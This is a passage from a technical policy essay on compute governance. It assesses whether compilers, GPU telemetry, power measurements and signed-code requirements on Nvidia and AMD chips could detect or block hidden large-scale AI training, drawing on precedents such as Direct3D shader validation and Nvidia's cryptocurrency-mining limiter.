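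The speed threshold exists because a developer wants to finish before the model is obsolete. To reach 10^26 operations within three years, a customer needs to average about 10^18 operations a second, however many jobs they divide the work into.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add misleading activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. That is a good argument for looking at totals, but they didn't test the method on any data. The method would also flag many companies that only run finished models at a large scale, and they accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs. A compiler could help clear some of these companies by confirming that their graphs contain no backward pass or weight updates.

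The method works less well if the parts rarely communicate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the machines training INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If each weight takes two bytes, a full set of updates for the trillion-parameter model is two terabytes. Sending it after every 4.8-second step requires more than 400 gigabytes a second, but sending it every 38 minutes requires less than one gigabyte a second on average. Providers might still notice this traffic, though they would have to share information to connect the jobs.

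One physical remedy, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but very slow ones to everything else. The group could still send out the text that a finished model writes, but not the much larger updates that training needs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem means that nobody can build a detector that always correctly determines whether a program trains a model. If such a detector existed, an inspector could give it a program that first performs an unrelated calculation and then trains a model. This program trains a model only if the calculation finishes, so the detector's answer would reveal whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine that.

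The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, such as Python. It is less of an obstacle for a single HLO graph without custom calls. The graph's fixed array sizes limit its memory, so it can be in only a finite number of states, and in principle a checker could examine them all. In practice there are far too many, since a single 16-by-64 array of 32-bit numbers has 2^32,768 possible values.

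Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent a checker from answering questions about how a program is written. A checker can always tell whether a graph contains a particular operation, or whether its outputs have the same shapes as its inputs. These checks are limited because a user can write the same computation in many ways.

A provider can still use an imperfect check. It can refuse any job that the checker can't show to be permitted, as the eBPF verifier does with programs. This might be reasonable for a handful of very large jobs if a person reviews each refusal. For thousands of smaller jobs, a statistical classifier would be more practical, though it would sometimes allow forbidden jobs and refuse permitted ones.

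### Experiments with compiler graphs

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a classifier can tell training from inference using compiler graphs. The nearest work has different aims. *ProGraML* (Cummins, 2020) converts programs into graphs that a neural network can classify, and supports XLA's format. *Deep Data Flow Analysis* (2020) tested ProGraML on recognizing which algorithm a program contains, and it made about a quarter fewer errors than earlier methods. In another test, it predicted whether a small program should run on a CPU or a GPU, and was wrong 13 percent of the time on AMD hardware and 20 percent on Nvidia's. None of the programs in these tests were written to deceive a classifier.

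A suitable set of graphs for testing a training detector may already exist. *TpuGraphs* (2023) describes a collection of HLO graphs from both training and inference programs, including image, speech and language models, that was built for predicting how fast programs run. Ordinary programs would probably be easy to classify because training produces updated weights. A harder and more useful test would include programs rewritten to avoid detection.

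### Experiments with telemetry and power

Researchers have run that harder test with other kinds of evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. In the last round, the person hiding the training could study the classifier's inner workings.

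A company that controls the GPU's software could forge such readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their classifier learned from labeled examples of training, inference and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor with a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else.

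Inspectors may not be able to put a sensor on every GPU, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates the power use of a whole data center. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, which makes power use rise and fall in a rhythm that a meter can measure.

| Study | Data | Ordinary workloads | Disguised training |
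|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected when the user had studied the classifier and the disguise was new to it |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings from one GPU | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one GPU | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged; all 188 hidden episodes found |
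| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-center power | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | The best of eight disguises hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but at most 13% of day-long runs |

An accurate classifier can still produce many false alarms when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. If those rates held for 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, it would flag about 99 training jobs and about 300 others, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

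The experiments also support looking for the optimizer in a compiler's graph, because the optimizer is hard to hide in the power draw too. Gargiulo and Kulp found that updating the weights causes a short, deep dip in power. Their added rule, which looks for this dip, greatly improved detection of the hardest disguise. Disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In the data-center study, the most effective disguise didn't slow the chips down, but in small experiments it required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model.

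These results may not carry over to real data centers. Kimpson's workloads all used one small model with 168 million parameters, and the data-center results came entirely from simulations. The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. When 18 windows of training were mixed into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector never raised an alarm for one kind of hidden training.

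A compiler could help inspectors make a cleaner recording of power use, because they could choose an executable whose graph contained no training and run it themselves. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest that temporary access to a company's code would give inspectors correctly labeled examples for a classifier.

Counting operations from power draw is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values multiplied and the chip's voltage. Suppose the declared operations fill half of the machine's capacity and could plausibly use anywhere from 1.0 to 1.3 units of energy each. A cheater could run them at 1.0 and use the difference for hidden operations that need only 0.6 units each. The hidden work could then fill 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 25 percent, of the machine's capacity while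 the total energy stayed within the range expected for the declared work.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs that power readings alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They found a schedule that could actually hide at least 41 percent. For the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, 41 percent of capacity over 58 days would be about 10^26 operations, enough for a hidden training run at California's threshold.

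With the strictest extra conditions, including the right to rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 percent, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations for the same cluster. A compiler could supply some of the information this requires, such as the number format and the operations in each step. Inspectors would still need proof that the chips ran the program the compiler described.

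## Could GPU makers require their own compiler?

Nvidia and AMD have much less control over how code reaches their chips than Google and Amazon do. Nvidia and AMD GPUs run machine code from any compiler that can produce it, and people outside the two companies have written several. A GPU maker that wanted to enforce checks through its own compiler would have to block tools that developers use today.

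### How code reaches an Nvidia GPU

Developers often program Nvidia GPUs in CUDA C++, a version of C++ with additions for GPUs. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* describes two steps that turn a program into machine code. A compiler first translates it into PTX, a low-level language that works across many models of GPU. Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, then turns the PTX into machine code for one kind of GPU and stores it in a file called a cubin.

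The developer can run the assembler before distributing the program, which produces a binary called a cubin, or distribute the PTX and let Nvidia's driver translate it on the user's machine. Many programs include both a cubin and PTX, so that they start quickly on current GPUs and still work on later ones. A cubin for version 8.6 of Nvidia's hardware also runs on version 8.9 but not on 9.0, while PTX written for version 8.0 can run on version 12.0.

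A check in the driver's translator would cover programs that arrive as PTX but not cubins, which are already machine code. NVIDIA promises compatibility only for machine code from its own tools. It doesn't support code written or edited by hand, but its GPUs still run it.

Some rival compilers still depend on Nvidia for the last step, translating PTX. One is Triton, which generates most of PyTorch's compiled GPU kernels. PyTorch explains that Triton takes a Python function through two formats of its own and one from LLVM before it produces PTX. Modular's compiler also relies on Nvidia's translator, ptxas. According to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*, when a new version of ptxas dropped support for older GPUs, Modular let users substitute a copy they had installed themselves. Someone trying to avoid a check in the newest ptxas could use the same option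 to select an old one.

Other developers write the machine code themselves or change what Nvidia's tools produce. In 2014, the programmer Scott Gray wrote maxas, an unofficial assembler for one generation of Nvidia GPUs, and used it to multiply matrices faster than Nvidia's library could. In 2025, DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, a library that edited the machine code from Nvidia's compiler and ran more than 10 percent faster in some cases as a result. Anthropic's engineers have also worked out parts of Nvidia's instruction set for themselves.

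Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, includes replacements for both Nvidia's driver and its compiler. Mesa's *NVK* describes a driver for nearly all Nvidia GPUs from the past decade. Faith Ekstrand introduced the driver's compiler, NAK. According to Phoronix's *Rust-Written NAK Compiler Merged For Nouveau/NVK In Mesa 24.0*, NAK took about half a year to develop before it joined Mesa, and it became the default for GPUs from 2018 onward. Mesa is mainly for graphics, so it is poorly suited to training a large model today. But Nvidia's chips run programs compiled by NAK, so they evidently don't require Nvidia's signature on a kernel.

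### What a check would learn from PTX

Even if every program arrived as PTX, Nvidia's compiler would have much less information about a workload than XLA gets from a full graph. PTX describes one kernel at a time and often leaves out how much data the kernel will process.

PyTorch's example is a Triton kernel that adds two arrays of 98,432 numbers in blocks of 1,024. The developer fixes the block size before compiling, so the compiler receives that number, but the kernel receives the length of the arrays only when it starts. The host program divides the length by the block size, rounds up and launches 97 copies of the kernel's code. The same compiled kernel could add arrays a thousand times as long, so the compiler can't count the operations a run will perform.

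Users may not compile many of their matrix-multiplication kernels at all, because Nvidia supplies them ready-made in its libraries. Lattner notes that even XLA usually calls these libraries when it runs on a GPU. Nvidia could easily sign its own libraries, but a signed matrix-multiplication kernel would work just as well in a forbidden training run as in a permitted one. To tell the two apart, Nvidia would need to know which kernels ran, in what order and on how much data. The compiler doesn't have that information, so the driver or the chip would have to record it.

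A newer format, CUDA Tile IR, might make individual kernels easier to interpret, though it still wouldn't show the whole model. PTX spells out what each GPU thread does, while Tile IR describes operations on whole blocks of an array. A check could therefore recognize the multiplication of two blocks much more easily in Tile IR than in the equivalent thread-by-thread code. Nvidia designed the format for speed and portability, and its *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* explains how Triton can produce it instead of PTX. In its early form, this feature worked only on Blackwell GPUs and didn't support every Triton operation. Developers were to choose between the two formats for each kernel.

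### AMD's open compiler

AMD's compiler is open source, and AMD publishes the instruction sets of its GPUs, so anyone can change the compiler or write a new one. Developers have usually compiled in advance for each kind of AMD GPU they wanted to support, and PyTorch's default list has fifteen kinds.

*SPIR-V on ROCm* (Yang, Voicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way to compile programs in ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. The developer compiles the program once into a version of SPIR-V, a standard intermediate format, and AMD's software translates it into machine code when a kernel first runs. This is already close to what a compiler check needs, because the program reaches the user's machine in a readable form and AMD's software finishes compiling it there.

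But AMD introduced SPIR-V for convenience and still lets developers ship machine code. If a file contains both SPIR-V and machine code for the right GPU, ROCm uses the machine code. AMD's SPIR-V can also include raw assembly instructions, which a check would have to analyze separately.

Mesa's ACO is a second open-source compiler for AMD GPUs. In *tinygrad + rusticl + aco*, the developer airlied (2023) describes using it on a consumer Radeon card to run a benchmark that trains an image model. This required some modifications to Mesa but not AMD's compiler.

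### What a GPU maker would have to change

The manufacturer would first have to stop accepting machine code from unknown sources. It could accept only PTX, SPIR-V or a similar format, and translate everything itself. Or it could also accept machine code that it had signed, so that its own libraries could still arrive in finished form. (A validator that accepted code from any compiler, like Native Client's, would avoid the signatures, but it would have to recognize a forbidden workload from machine code.)

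Software can already read and rewrite PTX automatically. *Guardian* (2024) describes a system that lets several customers share one GPU without reading or damaging one another's data. It extracts the PTX from a customer's program and from Nvidia's libraries, then adds instructions that keep every memory access inside the customer's share. For example, if that share runs from address 4,096 to 5,119, the added instructions redirect a write meant for address 6,000 to address 4,976, so the customer can damage only their own data. The system handled every instruction in the version of PTX it was built for. It needed no help from Nvidia, so a cloud provider could also build a PTX check. But such a system can't rewrite a kernel that arrives only as machine code, because there is no PTX to work on.

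Translating everything on the user's machine would cause some delay. Yang and colleagues found that a small kernel took about 70 to 100 milliseconds longer the first time it ran. In a large framework such as PyTorch, the delay can reach seconds for each new kernel. ROCm then stores the machine code and reuses it, as Nvidia's driver does with translated PTX. The delay would be negligible for a training run that lasts weeks.

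However, ROCm keeps the stored files in a folder that the user can write to, so a user could replace an approved file with a different program. The manufacturer would have to sign the stored files as well, or keep them where the user cannot change them.

On Nvidia's latest GPUs, from hardware version 10.0 onward, the driver can adapt a cubin made for one GPU to run on another in the same family. The adapted code is no longer the code that Nvidia signed, so the driver would have to check the original signature and add a new one.

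To require its own compiler, a GPU maker would have to enforce the rule somewhere the machine's owner can't alter. A check in the driver isn't enough, because people can write their own drivers. tinygrad's *AM Driver* describes one for recent consumer AMD GPUs. It works only when AMD's own driver is not loaded. tinygrad's *TinyGPU* describes software that runs both AMD and Nvidia GPUs from a Mac. For Nvidia GPUs, the software still installs Nvidia's compiler, but replacing Nvidia's driver would also remove any signature check in that driver.

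Firmware is a better place for a check, since recent GPUs already only load firmware that the manufacturer has signed. But firmware doesn't normally examine each kernel before it runs. A program puts the kernel's machine code in the GPU's memory and adds a command to a queue, and the chip carries out the command. The tinygrad driver for AMD bypasses the firmware component that usually schedules this work, so a check in that component would miss tinygrad's kernels.

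To enforce signatures on kernels, the chip would have to run code only from memory that trusted firmware had approved, and prevent programs from changing that memory afterward. Processors in ordinary computers have had similar protections for many years, but it is unclear whether firmware could add them to existing GPUs. *WarpGuard* (2026), which describes a way to verify the order of a program's steps across a CPU and a GPU, proposes hardware extensions to make injecting code into the GPU "structurally impossible". In the meantime, software could make injecting code harder.

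*WarpGuard* keeps its record of the kernel's steps in the GPU's main memory, where the kernel can access it. A malicious kernel could therefore erase that record before the CPU read it. A log of GPU activity would have the same problem.

Another difficulty is that many AI programs generate kernels as they run. PyTorch does this with Triton, and Nvidia supplies a library for compiling CUDA C++ while a program is running. Nobody can inspect and sign these kernels in advance, and *WarpGuard*'s offline analysis can't cover them. The manufacturer could run a signing service that compiled each new kernel on request, or put a protected compiler on every machine.

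A signing service would be fast enough for some development. maderix describes how Nvidia's AI agents explored more than 500 ways to speed up an attention kernel over seven days. That is about one every 20 minutes, so waiting a second for each signature would hardly slow them down. But Helion, the PyTorch project's kernel language, can generate and test hundreds of versions of a kernel from one description, so it would send many more requests. A protected compiler on each machine could handle those requests and would work offline, but its signing key would need the same protection from the customer as on TPUs.

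The last difficulty is that owners of GPUs already sold may never install an update. As on Trainium, a new generation would be easier to control, because old machine code usually won't run on it. Old PTX would still work, but it would have to pass through the new translator. Independent compilers would also need time to add support for the new GPUs. Mesa's developers say this can take them up to a year for a new Nvidia generation, because they have to wait for hardware and documentation.

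| Change | What an update could deliver | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reject unsigned machine code | A driver that refuses it | Owners could keep an old driver or write their own |
| Enforce the rule on the chip | Possibly firmware that does this on some existing GPUs | Other GPUs would need new hardware |
| Approve code generated during a run | A signing service, or a compiler in a protected part of the machine | Isolated clusters couldn't use the service, and a local signing key would need protection |
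| Cover GPUs already sold | New software for owners who cooperate | Owners who refuse the update |

### Microsoft's stamp on shaders

The closest precedent for these changes is Direct3D 12, Microsoft's system for running graphics programs on Windows. For years, it normally accepted shaders (small programs that run on the GPU) only if Microsoft's validator had stamped them.

Developers write these shaders in a language called HLSL, and Microsoft's compiler turns them into an intermediate format called DXIL. The validator then checks that the DXIL follows the format's rules and uses only features that the chosen version of the shader standard allows. If the shader passes, the validator hashes the file and writes the hash into it as the stamp. When a game loads the shader, Direct3D calculates the hash again and rejects the shader if the two don't match. The GPU maker's driver then translates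 the DXIL into machine code.

The stamp gave Direct3D some assurance that a shader was well formed and had not changed since validation. It gave no information about the shader's purpose. Microsoft's *Open Sourcing DXIL Validator Hash* (2024) explains that the company never intended the stamp as a security feature.

The stamp would have been a poor safeguard because, like the hash in Trainium's NEFF files, it needed no secret key. Anyone who knew how to calculate it could put it on any file. The only protection was that Microsoft didn't publish the method, but outsiders worked it out and posted it on GitHub. Microsoft's *Validator Hashing* shows that it was MD5, an old and widely known hash, with a few lines changed, mainly to move the number that records the file's length.

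Most of the people Microsoft describes had legitimate reasons to do this. Some wanted to compile Windows shaders on Linux or a Mac, where Microsoft's tools worked badly or weren't available. Others were building software that translates shaders from another format while a game runs, and found the validator too slow. Makers of profiling tools needed to insert extra instructions into shaders that already had a stamp. Microsoft described getting around the validator as "commonplace" by the time it changed the system.

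Direct3D always had an official exception for developers. It skipped the hash test if a developer turned on experimental shader features, which also requires putting Windows into developer mode. This let people test unfinished features on their own machines, but a game company couldn't expect its customers to change that setting.

In July 2024, Microsoft said it would publish the hash method and provide an official way to avoid the test. Microsoft's *Agility SDK 1.716.0-preview & 1.615-retail* (2025) announced the change the following January. A developer can now replace the hash with a fixed value, the byte 01 repeated sixteen times, and Direct3D will pass the shader to the driver without testing it. This works on ordinary users' machines if the shader uses only released features. The byte 02 repeated sixteen times marks a shader from a preview compiler, and such shaders still run only in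 developer mode with experimental features turned on.

Direct3D still checks ordinary hashes by default, but anyone can now opt out by using an official bypass. Direct3D's debugging tools, when turned on, run the validator on shaders that use the bypass and report any errors without blocking them. Microsoft had decided that helping developers find mistakes would serve them better than maintaining a check that many of them had already gotten around.

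A GPU maker could avoid Microsoft's technical mistake by using a real signature and keeping the key on its own servers. But the people who needed to avoid the validator could no longer do so themselves. The manufacturer would have to sign code for their translators and profiling tools, or grant exceptions that a hostile user could try to exploit.

### Shaders in web browsers

Web browsers have been stricter and don't let pages submit their own machine code to the GPU. WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages use the GPU, requires pages to supply shaders (programs that run on the GPU) in the language WGSL. The browser checks each shader and translates it into a format that the computer's graphics software accepts, and the GPU maker's driver then produces the machine code.

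This restriction protects the user from the page. WebKit's *Web High Level Shading Language*, an earlier proposal for WebGPU's language, explains that a shader must not be able to read or write data that doesn't belong to its web page. Otherwise a malicious site could copy what other programs were showing on the screen.

The browser can enforce translation because the page's author doesn't control it. The computer's owner can still install a different program and use the GPU directly. A cloud provider could limit its customers much as a browser limits a page's author by denying them direct access to the machines, as Google did with TPUs until 2021. That would make a compiler check much harder to avoid, even on today's GPUs.

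Chromium's *WebGPU Technical Report* identifies the browser's WGSL compiler as a new target for attackers, since any web page can send it a program. A compiler that received programs from every GPU customer would have the same problem. A bug could give one customer access to another's designs or, worse, to the signing key.

WebGPU and Direct3D check shaders for safety and compatibility. A badly formed shader might crash a driver or behave differently on another GPU, and an unsafe one might read someone else's data. As with eBPF, the rules are precise, and a developer whose shader fails can usually correct it and still get the same picture. A policy check would reject working programs because of what they are for. The developer would have no mistake to correct and much more reason to disguise the program.

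### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict one kind of workload as a matter of commercial policy. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many GPUs that gamers couldn't find them. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed, and that it would sell miners a separate line of products.

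HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that Nvidia accidentally removed the mining limit from some cards by releasing a test driver that included internal development code. A month earlier, an Nvidia spokesman had said that the limit didn't depend on the driver alone, because a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the firmware. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies. In 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that ran at full speed on most of the cards that had the limit, without Nvidia's help.

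The limit was still an example of a GPU maker recognizing a workload and acting against it. Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target, since every miner had to perform the same calculation to earn money. Someone training a model can choose from many designs and rewrite the code in many ways. The accident also shows that signing drivers doesn't help if the manufacturer signs one without the check. Nvidia's engineers will always need unrestricted versions, and a single leak could undermine the check on every GPU that accepts the leaked version.

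### The manufacturer's incentives

To require its own compiler, Nvidia would have to take away some of the control over the chip that its customers pay for. Lattner argues that a company spending $100 million on a cluster will want the full power of the chip and won't accept a simplified interface. On a cluster that expensive, a 10 percent speedup, which DeepGEMM exceeded, is worth about $10 million. If Nvidia required customers to use PTX, they could still do a good deal of hand tuning, but they couldn't edit the finished machine code unless Nvidia agreed to sign the edits.

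Competition law could be another obstacle. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and a rule that only its own compiler may produce code for its chips could exclude rivals. Qualcomm agreed in June 2026 to buy Modular for $3.9 billion, and its chief executive presented the deal as a challenge to CUDA. If Nvidia then blocked Modular's compiler, or took weeks to approve its output, Qualcomm would have an obvious complaint. France's competition authority warned in 2024 about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA.

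Nvidia could reply that the restriction was necessary for safety. In Epic Games v. Apple, American courts accepted security as a legitimate reason for Apple to keep rival app stores off the iPhone. But the argument would be weaker if Nvidia blocked more than it needed to, for example by banning Triton when it could check the PTX that Triton produces. A law requiring every GPU maker to adopt the check would give Nvidia a stronger defense and prevent AMD from winning customers by leaving it out.

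Foreign buyers would probably distrust a GPU that refuses unsigned code, for the reasons Nvidia gave against kill switches, and some could buy from another company. According to maderix, AMD's MI355X came within 10 percent of Nvidia's B200 on some tests of running finished models in 2026. If only Nvidia required its own compiler, a buyer could get similar performance from AMD with an open one. If the United States imposed the rule on both companies, Chinese buyers would have another reason to choose Huawei. The largest AI companies can also design their own chips. OpenAI announced one, Jalapeno, in June 2026, and would control its compiler as well.

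Nvidia has some reasons to agree. A compulsory compiler would tie developers more closely to its software, though this would also worry competition authorities. The requirement might also persuade the US government to allow sales it would otherwise forbid. Nvidia has made its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which suggests it will impose conditions on customers when its access to export markets is at risk.

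### Limiting the rule to large clusters or exports

Supporters of a check could answer many of these objections by narrowing the rule. Gamers, universities and small companies aren't training the models that worry regulators. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a cluster would need about 7,900 GPUs to reach 10^26 operations in a year. A rule could exempt much smaller clusters, although someone could still split a training run among several of them.

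Only a few companies buy thousands of GPUs, and they deal directly with Nvidia or a large cloud provider. The contract could require the compiler check, and the seller could help each buyer install it. But these buyers also have the most bargaining power, the best engineers and the most handwritten kernels. Anthropic and OpenAI would need more exceptions than almost anyone else, and they could do the most with workloads that aren't checked.

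A GPU would also need a way to detect that it was part of a large cluster. The check could go on the connections between chips. The firmware could let a server with eight GPUs run any code, but open fast links to other servers only if all the code came from the approved compiler. Developers could then experiment freely on a single server. This would still require enforcement on the chip, and the owner might try to connect the servers through ordinary network cards that the GPU's firmware doesn't control.

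Nvidia has already designed separate chips for export to China, such as the H20, and could build a signature check into a new one before selling any. No older units of that model would need updating, and customers elsewhere could still use other compilers. Nvidia introduced its mining limit in a similar way, applying it to a new card and leaving existing ones alone.

However, the buyer of an exported chip may have its government's help, and can study the chip for years in a building that American inspectors can't enter. The buyer could also use smuggled GPUs that lack the check. Because a GPU compiler mostly receives separate kernels, the check might stop unapproved code from running without revealing whether the approved code was training a model. An exporter that only wanted to limit who used the chips, and for how long, could use an offline license instead of controlling the compiler.
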